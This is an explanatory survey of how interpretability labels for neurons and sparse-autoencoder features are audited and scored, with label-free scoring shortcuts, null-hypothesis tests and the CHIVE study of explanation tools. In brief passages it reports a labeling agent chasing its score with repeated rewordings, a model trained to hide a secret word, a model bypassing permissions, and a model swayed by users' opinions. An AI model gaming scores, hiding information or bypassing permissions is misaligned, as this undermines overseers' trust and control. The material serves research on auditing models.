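Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that a neuron's label can depend on which texts researchers search. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model from Google, and read the ten sentences that activated a neuron most. Judging by its top sentences from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. Its top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and mostly reported historical events, while those from novels described people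 taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

The researchers then annotated sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but only 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. They found patterns about as often, in 82% of sets, when the top sentences came from directions picked at random. But the patterns changed with the collection of sentences, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to each collection covering a narrow slice of English and to BERT representing similar sentences by similar lists of numbers. The sentences that lie furthest in any direction will therefore tend to resemble each other. A held-out test on more Quora questions would have confirmed the label about songs, so a label needs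 to be tested on sentences from a different source.

Huang and colleagues audited Bills and colleagues' neuron labels. They chose 300 at random from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing things the label covers, and checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large body of text for words that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered those words.

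Across the 300 labels, neurons fired on 64% of the things their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the things on which the neurons fired. A neuron labeled "days of the week", for instance, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The labels did contain some information, because a score combining the two percentages was 0.56 for the real pairs and zero when the labels were paired with random neurons. Labels with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), but this is limited evidence against simulation scores, because all the labels scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is hard to detect in so narrow a range.

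Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons with a given label affect what the model writes. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, setting them to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most such tasks, changing neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than changing neurons chosen at random. Wrong labels may not fully explain this result, because they found no task where changing any single neuron altered the model's behavior. That is one reason most later work labels sparse autoencoder features instead.

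### Audits of autoencoder features

In a project for the SPAR research program, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. They wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activations, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits, mention any clear effect on the output, and fit in a sentence or two. Of the 50 labels, 19 (38%) failed to meet these standards.

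| Failure | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that left out a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| Described the input, though the feature is mainly about the next word | 7 | A feature that anticipates a word to do with applications |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for what amounts to times and dates in event announcements |

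Some of the faults counted in the 38% are much more serious than others. The three unclear labels were accurate, and the seven that missed an effect on the output may still correctly describe what activates the feature. The other nine labels, 18% of the 50, were wrong about the input. With only 50 features, the overall failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 52%. Both reviewers also judged the labels against a standard they had written themselves.

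In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers examine a much larger set, the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9b. Each feature came with labels from three language models and automatic scores, including detection and fuzzing. Each expert made 138 to 168 judgments by hand in about two hours, and a classifier then extended these judgments to the remaining features.

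In all three sets of results, between 45% and 51% of features fell in the "well explained" category. Another 43% to 46% fell in a category for features that fire on texts with no coherent pattern, which no label could describe correctly. Only 5% to 9% fell in the two categories for labels that had missed a pattern. If this is accurate, better proposers would fix only a small part of the problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge, however, that features best described by their effect on the output might need their own category, and an expert who looks only at inputs could easily mistake such a feature for noise.

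Another kind of failure can't be found by checking labels one at a time. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The second feature's label, "references to 'state'", was accurate. But the network's autoencoder had divided the words between the two features arbitrarily, and an expert noticed this only by comparing them.

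No correct answers exist for features, so Kim and colleagues built a reference set to measure the experts' accuracy. They used the 233 features that at least one expert had fully categorized by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors each judged these features from the same evidence, without seeing the experts' answers. The author then read Claude's written reasons before choosing a final category. This is an odd choice for a study about the risks of letting language models check each other, because a persuasive reason from Claude could have swayed the author. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the reference set reflects the author's interpretation and is not independent truth.

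Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, measures agreement with the reference set. The experts' own judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29, so the percentages for all 16,384 features are rough. Each expert's combined results scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely better than the 0.36 of a rule that used the automatic scores and no human judgment. The rule and the experts made different mistakes, though. The rule recognized 10% of the features that had no coherent pattern and rated 58% of them as well explained, while the experts recognized 67% to 87%.

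Before looking at the texts, one expert read the phrases that the labeling models agreed on, and later reversed three judgments. The other two experts formed their own hypotheses first and did not show this pattern. Kim and colleagues call the pattern anchoring and recommend that interfaces present the texts first. The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is slight. One of the three reversals may well have been correct. The expert rejected the models' proposal, "missing", after finding few matches, then accepted it on noticing phrases such as "citation omitted".

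### Labels based on what a feature does

A label such as "mentions of self-employment" describes what activates a feature. To explain a refusal, a lender needs to know how the feature affects the model's output, for instance whether it makes a refusal more likely. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) points out that these can be quite different, and criticizes the practice of choosing features for controlling a model's output based on the texts that activate them most strongly.

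*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a feature that fires on text about business competition. Amplifying it makes the model produce words about war. Neither fact alone describes the feature well, but together they suggest that it promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

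They propose two ways to get the second half of the description. Both give a proposer a list of output tokens, not texts. *Vocabulary projection* uses the last step of a language model, which multiplies an internal list of numbers by a table *W*_U to get a score for every token the model could write next. Applying this step directly to the feature's direction *v* gives

*w* = *W*_U LayerNorm(*v*),

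where LayerNorm is the model's standard rescaling. The proposer, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores in *w* and the 50 with the lowest. *Token change* is an experiment. The researchers run 32 random passages through the model, force the feature to a high value, and give the proposer the tokens whose scores change most.

They tested the resulting labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the target model writes three sets of text, one with this feature amplified and two with a different random feature amplified in each. A judge picks the set that matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table shows the share of labels that passed, for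 autoencoder features from the main stream of activations in Gemma-2-2B.

| Evidence given to the proposer | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top texts | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Token change | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three together | 66.6% | 64.9% |

Compared with the usual procedure, combining the evidence raised scores by 10 points on the input test and nearly 16 on the output test. It is a little surprising that information about the output also improves predictions about the *input*. The output tokens may help the proposer choose between several hypotheses that all fit the top texts. Still, about a third of the combined labels failed each test, and neither test is demanding. The label "French cities" would easily pass the input test, since the five positive sentences would include phrases like "in Paris" and the five neutral ones might not mention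 any place.

The gains were smaller for neurons in Llama 3.1. For these neurons, the researchers could also test labels from a procedure that writes several candidates from the top texts and keeps the one with the best simulation score. These labels passed the input test 89.8% of the time, against 85.6% for a single label, and the output test 39% of the time, against 36.9%. Choosing among candidates helped mainly on the input side, which is what the simulation score measures.

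Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output tokens to find inputs for "dead" features, which had never fired on any text in the usual collection. They activated 62% of such features in the main stream and 9% of those from another part of the network. The method is useful for finding inputs, but its success provides little evidence about whether the labels were right, because the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts per feature and counted a single activation as success. Most successes came from a prompt with one token after the start marker, not from a sentence written to fit the label.

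### Agents that test rival labels

When nobody tries to refute a label, an obvious remedy is to have its proposer try. An agent (a language model that can use tools over many steps) can write "We met in July", run it through the network and see from the feature's response that the label "French cities" is wrong. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early example called MAIA, which generates and edits images to find out what a neuron in an image network responds to. More recently, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) asks its agent for a "precise, falsifiable hypothesis" about a network component. The prompt lists the hypotheses that have already failed, and the agent has to address why they failed.

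*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that keeps several rival labels for the same feature. For each label, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not. It then ranks the labels on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and revises them based on their weakest results. If two quite different labels do equally well, it reports both.

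Revising the label helped with one feature. The original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding, particularly in technology and troubleshooting, but didn't mention that the texts activating the feature were in informal French. Texts written to fit the best revised label activated the feature 2.5 standard deviations more than their matched controls did, whereas texts written to fit the original label made no difference.

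The overall results are less convincing. The researchers compared each original label with up to four revisions and reported how often a revision ranked first. This happened for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's result is just below that figure, and Claude's is just above it, at 50 of 60 features when chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first 37% of the time, almost twice the 20% expected by chance. The revisions often resemble each other, so they don't amount to four separate chances, and the right baseline is probably somewhat below 80%. A direct comparison between the original label and the final one would be much more informative.

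Parkhamchuk and Payne compared Delphi more directly with their own agent, which they designed to address the failures they had found in the 50 labels. The agent could write texts that should activate a feature, texts that should not, pairs differing in a single element, and edge cases meant to disprove its current hypothesis. In one investigation, it wrote sentences about music videos to check whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature, and found that the feature was about recorded evidence instead. It also corrected a false Delphi label that described a feature as responding to the word "on", when the feature responds to nouns about television.

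On 27 features, the agent's labels averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and a measure of similarity in meaning, while Delphi's averaged 83.8%. Each method scored higher on 13 features. The agent's investigations cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, but by these scores the extra testing did not produce better labels.

This is partly because the agent could see its scores and worked to raise them. On one feature, it tested four theories and then spent 45 consecutive attempts rewording its label to gain two percentage points. The researchers had given it a tool for amplifying features to see their effect on the output, but it rarely used the tool because labels about output do not raise the scores. Human experts who considered these effects and edge cases averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, their label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% in detection, while Delphi's "The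 phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The agent's labels may therefore be better than its average suggests, but showing that would require a better scorer.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark, reverses the task by giving agents a concept and asking them to find the matching feature. Across 20 tasks, frontier models were good at finding features that fire selectively on the concept, but scored 65.8 overall, compared with 85.6 for features that experts had selected. The gap was wider on steering (31.5 against 57.8), which tests whether amplifying the feature changes the output as intended. Some agents used counterexamples well. Two that were looking for a feature for housing advertisements rejected a candidate because it also fired weakly on other advertisements. But GLM-5.2, looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, wrote control texts to rule out general medical paperwork and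 still chose a feature that fired strongly on a patient's medical history with no symptoms in it.

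## What label scores measure when the label is empty

Most comparisons of feature labels rely on a score, such as how often a language model answers fuzzing questions correctly when given the label. Checking by hand whether high-scoring labels are correct is slow. It is quicker to test the score itself by computing it where there is little or nothing to find. Researchers have done this with networks that had learned nothing, autoencoders with random parts, and scoring rules that ignore the label.

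### Features of an untrained network

A language model starts with random weights, and everything it learns comes from adjusting them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on both trained and random versions of the same models, then labeled and scored the features in the usual way.

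They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Some of the random versions were the models as they were before training. For others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the network or everywhere except the embeddings, which turn each token into a list of numbers. They also built a control whose features no proposer should be able to label well. In this control, the trained model received a new list of random numbers for every token, so the input for "papers" was different each time. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

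For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear gap in single-layer models, so the result doesn't hold for every network.

An untrained network can have features because its input already has structure. Each token has a fixed embedding, and any text contains only a few of the many possible tokens. Suppose the network's input is a sum of embeddings, *x* = *z*₁*e*₁ + *z*₂*e*₂ + …, in which nearly every *z* is zero. Multiplying by a random table of weights *W* gives

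*Wx* = *z*₁(*We*₁) + *z*₂(*We*₂) + …,

which is the same sparse sum with new directions. An autoencoder can find the direction *We*₁, and that feature will fire on the first token. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this structure or even sharpen it. The control had no fixed embeddings, so there was nothing to preserve.

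### A correct label for an untrained feature

The scores for random networks may have been accurate. In one untrained model, the three texts that activated a feature most strongly were about abrasive papers, a proofreading service and vehicle documents, and the feature fired on "papers" in all of them. According to its label, the word "papers" often refers to written documents. A scorer that used this label to predict that the feature fires on "papers" would be right. Heap and colleagues anticipate this reply, noting that even a random network performs a basic computation on its input, which an autoencoder may describe faithfully.

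The reply seems right. Fuzzing measures how well a description predicts where a feature fires, and a description can do that even if the network is untrained, so the experiment doesn't show that fuzzing is broken. But if correct labels can come from a network that has learned nothing, a long list of them is not evidence of what a trained network has learned. Suppose a lender used a network with random weights to decide applications. One feature might fire on "self-employed", and "mentions of self-employment" would be a correct label for it. The refusals would still be arbitrary, and an applicant would learn nothing about lending policy from the label.

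Some labels in the random networks were wrong. One feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The proposer model labeled it "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", and seems to have supplied a meaning only because it was asked for one. A few examples can't show how often such labels score well.

Trained and random networks do differ in how many tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens, which is zero if the feature fires on only one token. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained networks, but in the random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise. In the random networks, features that responded to more tokens also had worse labels, whereas some features in the trained networks responded to many tokens and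 their labels still predicted their activation well. Those features are the best candidates for learned concepts, but they can't be seen in an average over 100 features.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the network trained and randomized the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's first layer determines when each feature fires, and its second layer holds the features' directions. The researchers tried three variants on Gemma-2-2B:

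- The directions were random and could not change.
- The directions could change, but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
- The first layer's weights were random and could not change, so training could adjust only the directions and how strong a response had to be before a feature fired.

GPT-4o mini labeled 200 features from each autoencoder. Another copy of the model then used each label to judge which of 100 texts activated the feature; half of them did. It was right 90% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder's labels and 88% of the time (87% in the paper's abstract) with labels from the autoencoder whose directions stayed near their random starting points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the difference could easily be noise.

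The experiment doesn't quite show that nearly meaningless features get excellent labels. A label score depends on when a feature fires, which the first layer determines, and in the variant that scored 88% the first layer was free to learn. When the first layer was random, only about 30% of features scored above 70%. So the scores barely changed when the researchers constrained something the scores don't directly measure, but fell a long way when the firing patterns were random. The 30% fits with the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in random directions of BERT. In both cases, though, the network had been trained, so a random direction could pick up something it had learned.

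A cosine of 0.8 is also less strict than it sounds. Such a direction can be written as

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*,

where *r* is the random starting point and *u* is any direction perpendicular to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, almost every direction of interest is nearly perpendicular to *r*, so a feature can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of their 73,728 features getting within 0.8 of a given true direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a feature might be quite useful at 0.6.

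Their other results answer this objection in part. One measure, causal editing, tests whether swapping features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it thinks Parisians speak. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.72 and the constrained one 0.73. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which leaves at most 0.31 for *u*, the score fell only to 0.68. On a test of how well single features detect concepts such as sentiment, however, the constrained autoencoder got 0.66 against 0.72. (The abstract's figure of 0.69 comes from the variant with fully random directions.)

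Korznikov and colleagues' best evidence that an autoencoder can perform well without finding the right features comes from artificial data, where they knew all 3,200 true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four standard designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the data. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers present their work as a criticism of how autoencoders are evaluated, not of autoencoders themselves.

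### Getting the answer by counting marks

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) asks how well a rule that ignores both the label and the words can do on a label test. The main example is fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features with their labels. A typical test there has 20 texts on which the feature fires and five on which it doesn't, all with some tokens marked.

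If the feature fires on a text, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. If the feature doesn't fire, there are no activations to compare, so the software marks *n* tokens at random. *n* is the average number of active tokens in the texts where the feature fires, rounded up. This average counts every token with an activation above zero, so *n* is usually larger than the number of marks in those texts.

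For example, suppose a "French cities" feature fires at 10 on "Lyon" and at 1 on the "in" before it, and the other 19 texts follow the same pattern. Each of these 20 texts gets one mark, on the city, but has two active tokens. So *n* is 2, and "The soup was cold" gets two marks. Someone who knew no English could sort all 25 texts by counting marks. Chen found a real test in which every silent text had two marks and every other text had one. Across tests of 500 random features from the language model GPT-2 small, silent texts averaged 3.6 marks and the others 1.9.

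Chen's count rule answers "no" if a text has exactly *n* marks and "yes" otherwise. It gets every silent text right and errs only on the roughly 6% of other texts that also have *n* marks. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups of texts, was 0.969, or about (1 + 0.94) / 2. The language models that Neuronpedia had used as scorers got 0.838 on the same tests. Always answering "yes" would be right on 20 of 25 texts but has a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

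The rule requires *n*, which the software computes from the feature's activations and never gives to the scorer. Chen therefore also tried rules that don't use *n*.

| Scorer or rule | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the label | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with the label | 0.812 |
| "No" if the text has *n* marks | 0.969 |
| "Yes" if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the test | 0.905 |
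| "Yes" if its marks are all next to each other | 0.924 |
| "Yes" if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 |

Chen came up with the two middle rules that don't use *n* only after seeing the data, so they could have done well by luck, like the winners among 200 empty loan concepts. To check, Chen kept both rules unchanged and ran them on 500 new features. They scored 0.902 and 0.913, against 0.844 for the language models. But on the 27 available tests of features from Gemma-2-2B, the first rule's lead over the language models was too uncertain to count, and the second rule did worse than the language models.

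The ninth-token rule works because the software cuts most texts so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens. The rule also scores higher because the random number generator restarts from the same seed each time and so marks the same positions in silent texts. If those positions were truly random, the rule's score would fall to 0.880.

Other tests have similar flaws. The current version of Delphi marks every silent text at the same position, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978 on tests that Chen built by the same method. For the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues labeled, the published files list the five texts with the strongest activations first. Predicting high activation throughout those five texts and none elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, while GPT-4's simulations from the labels got 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't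 have exploited this order because it had no access to it, but its score looks less impressive when a rule that ignores the words does better.

Varying the settings of a scoring procedure doesn't reveal such flaws. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Chen, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that these settings affect scores more than the design of the autoencoder does, and that fuzzing is the least stable measure. But a shortcut that is present under every setting adds nothing to the variation in scores.

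### Do scorers use the shortcut?

To test whether language models ignore the number of marks and do the task as intended, Chen rebuilt the tests so that each silent text had the same marks as one of the other texts. The counting and ninth-token rules then did no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.861 when Chen reran the original tests and almost the same on the rebuilt ones, so it had not been relying on the count. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on position, since it was 24 percentage points less likely to accept a text on which the feature fired if the middle token had no mark. But such texts may just be harder, and Chen could not run the model on the rebuilt tests because Google had already retired it.

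The 0.838 therefore probably didn't come from counting marks, but a reader can't tell that from the number alone. Chen proposes a stricter standard, in which a score counts as evidence for a label only if two conditions hold. The score must be higher than that of the best label-free rule on the same texts, and the same scorer must fail to beat that rule when given a shuffled label (one that belongs to another feature).

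The shuffled label matters even on the rebuilt tests. The scorer sees five texts at a time, and the feature fires in most of them. If a city is marked in four texts and "soup" is marked in the fifth, the scorer could reject the fifth by comparing it with the others, whatever the label was.

Chen applied the shuffled-label control to simulation, where the labels did better. The texts were 64-token passages of ordinary web text, cut at random so that the strongest activation could be anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set options instead of writing text. Across 49 features, its predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.331 given the right labels and 0.013 given shuffled ones. Always guessing the middle token gave 0.003. An open model, Llama 3.1 8B, got 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Labels can therefore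 carry real information that a scorer can use.

Jev's scores were higher, at 0.478, on Neuronpedia's own 17-token texts. A further experiment that varied length and centering separately showed that this difference came from the length of the texts rather than from the shortcut.

These results concern how high the scores are, but most researchers use scores to compare features or autoencoders. A shortcut that raised every score equally would not affect these comparisons. Chen compared Jev's rankings of the 49 features on the two sets of texts and found a rank correlation of 0.73, with no sign that the shortcut had reordered them. This is weak reassurance, because when Chen planted a position clue in some features' texts, the test detected no harm in 200 attempts. The planted clue had barely changed the ranking, so nobody knows whether the test would detect a shortcut that changed it substantially.

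Fuzzing comparisons can also depend on small differences. One published comparison of two autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B found median scores of 0.76 and 0.73. Removing the clues from the marks changed the gap in Llama's scores by only 0.004. However, Llama's scores had already ranked the two autoencoders in the opposite order, by a margin small enough to be chance.

The shuffled-label control can show that a label isn't empty, but not that it is correct. For example, "French cities" would easily beat "days of the week" as a label for the feature that fires on any capitalized word after "in".

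### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time reported activity in the fish's brain related to the emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Reporting the best of 200 empty concepts without mentioning the other 199 is the same error.

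*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem and needs a similar reform. An explanation of a network is an estimate from limited data, like an estimate of a drug's effect, so researchers should report its uncertainty and test it against a null hypothesis, a specific account of how the result could have arisen without the claimed mechanism. Researchers can build this null hypothesis by randomizing the network's weights and rerunning the analysis.

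The test works as follows. Compute some measure of fit for the trained network, such as an average label score. Then compute it for *B* randomized networks. The p-value is

*p* = (1 + number of randomized networks that fit at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

If seven of 100 randomized networks fit at least as well as the trained one, *p* is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 0.05. With only one, it is 1/2, so a single randomized network can raise doubts about a score but can't establish that the trained network's score is better.

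*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomized copies.

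The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, since much of it is already present in the tokens and survives random layers, just as "papers" did. On this view, the relevant measure is how much the trained network adds. An experiment with place names measured this directly by randomizing a small Pythia model but keeping its trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the randomized layers, this fell to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the randomized ones. Randomizing the embeddings as well would have tested a different claim, so the report has to include the choice of null hypothesis.

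For feature labels, the test takes a lot of computing time. Each randomized network needs its own autoencoder, and Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a powerful chip to train one for Gemma-2-2B. Training twenty would take ten days on the same chip, before any labeling. That is practical for a laboratory that wants to make claims about a whole set of features, but perhaps not for every small study. The argument does not require the test for exploratory work, which seems right, since proposing a label requires no null hypothesis until somebody claims the label is true.

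Even a very low p-value would not rule out rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network with two internal parts, A and B, that each copy a yes/no input. The output is "yes" if either part is "yes". Switching off either part changes nothing, so the other part alone seems to explain the output. Both explanations fit every input perfectly and are equally simple. But when the input is "no", forcing either part to "yes" changes the output to "yes", which an explanation based only on the other part fails to predict. The right explanation therefore needs both parts.

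## Explaining a single decision after reading the transcript

Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer usually has the transcript, meaning the prompt and the model's response. An interpretability tool lets them read the model's activations as well. No proposer sees more than this, and it makes the tool's contribution hard to judge, because a capable language model can write a plausible explanation from the transcript alone. To find out what the internals add, researchers have to compare an explainer that has the tool with an otherwise identical one that only reads the transcript. (Scores for feature labels needed a similar comparison, with rules that ignore the label.)

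### A mistake about random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison with CHIVE, their system for investigating odd behavior by editing prompts. In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. A function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

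The investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, then edited the prompt and collected 30 new responses after each edit. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" cut the errors to one in 30. Gemma was wrong 57% of the time when they were named "upper" and "lower", and 20% of the time when they were named "range" and "offset". Showing Gemma the function without the rest of the script made no real difference. The investigator convincingly concluded that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma.

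Its report was less careful elsewhere. It listed the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code as refuted, but the error rate fell from 87% to 43% when the prompt asked Gemma to look for bugs, and that result doesn't refute the idea. The comparison of tools uses only the measured results, so mistakes like this don't affect it.

Karvonen and colleagues also guard against hindsight. Before any experiment, the screening model writes one yes/no question that defines the behavior. A separate model answers that question for every response, so the investigator can't change what counts as the behavior after seeing the results.

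Each investigation typically involves 5 to 15 edits and produces up to four claims that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims also sound plausible, because the investigator thought those edits were worth testing. Another model describes each edit without seeing its effect, so the wording can't reveal whether the claim is true.

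### Predictions with and without the tools

A predictor model read each transcript with a claim about it and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the example of a model trained to make users guess a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle revealed the word, "tree".
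- A natural-language autoencoder writes a free description of the activations at a chosen token.
- The sparse autoencoder tool returned the labels of the 15 strongest features at each chosen token.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

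| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers got the same result with a second target model, with more or fewer tool calls, and on all 4,433 claims before filtering for quality. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

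The test has a selection effect favoring the transcript. The investigator that thought of the edits had read the prompt and the responses but not the activations, so it would seldom have claimed a cause that only the internals would reveal, though it could learn from each experiment as it went.

### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did take the tools into account, since each tool changed the predictor's yes/no answer on roughly a tenth of the claims. With the natural-language autoencoder, the change was usually toward "this edit will have no effect". That lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%, so the two effects roughly canceled out.

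Karvonen and colleagues think the tools gave the wrong kind of information. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but a reader could already see both in the transcript. The descriptions stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these hints to the predictions made from the transcript improved the score by only 0.001.

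Evidence from inside a model can also support a rationalization, as one failure shows. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That is the name of a famous streamer, but it was also the default value for a different tool listed in the prompt. Changing that default eliminated the behavior, so Gemma had copied it. The autoencoder's descriptions at that name were about giving examples of famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that the default mattered from 56% to 32%. The descriptions may have been accurate about what the activations represented, but they led the predictor to a plausible but wrong reason for the choice.

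The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests, where researchers trained an odd habit into a model and an auditor had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the tools worked because such a habit shows up as something foreign to the prompt, as the word "tree" did. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt, and the activations also reflect everything else in the prompt.

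Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses, which people can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four causes that the developers of natural-language autoencoders had found with their tool. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained mismatched pairs of prompts and responses. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have given hints unintentionally. Still, the result suggests that finding a hypothesis is often easier than testing it.

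### "Why did it?" and "would it have?"

Another experiment in the same paper comes close to isolating the problem with explaining a known answer. Users asked a model whether the author of an online post had behaved badly, and added their own opinion. The researchers selected 300 cases in which the model agreed with the user. In half of them, the user's opinion had changed the model's answer, and in the other half, the model would have given the same answer without it.

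Opus 4.8 read these transcripts and explained why the model had answered as it did. It cited the user's opinion every time, so its explanations were useless for distinguishing cases where the opinion mattered from cases where it did not. It did much better when the researchers asked whether removing the opinion would change the answer. For Qwen3-8B, it said yes in 67% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 12% of the others.

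The user's opinion fits the answer equally well in both halves, so the explainer cites it every time it is asked for reasons. The other question requires a prediction that could turn out wrong, which seems to make the explainer consider what else would have led to the same answer. This question is easy to adopt because it needs no access to activations.

### What the tools are used for in practice

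Anthropic uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a post about the CHIVE results, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a typical finding, that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions without that view, which is an untested causal claim. Most of the case studies in system cards have no transcript-only comparison, so it is impossible to know how much the tools contributed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like CHIVE.

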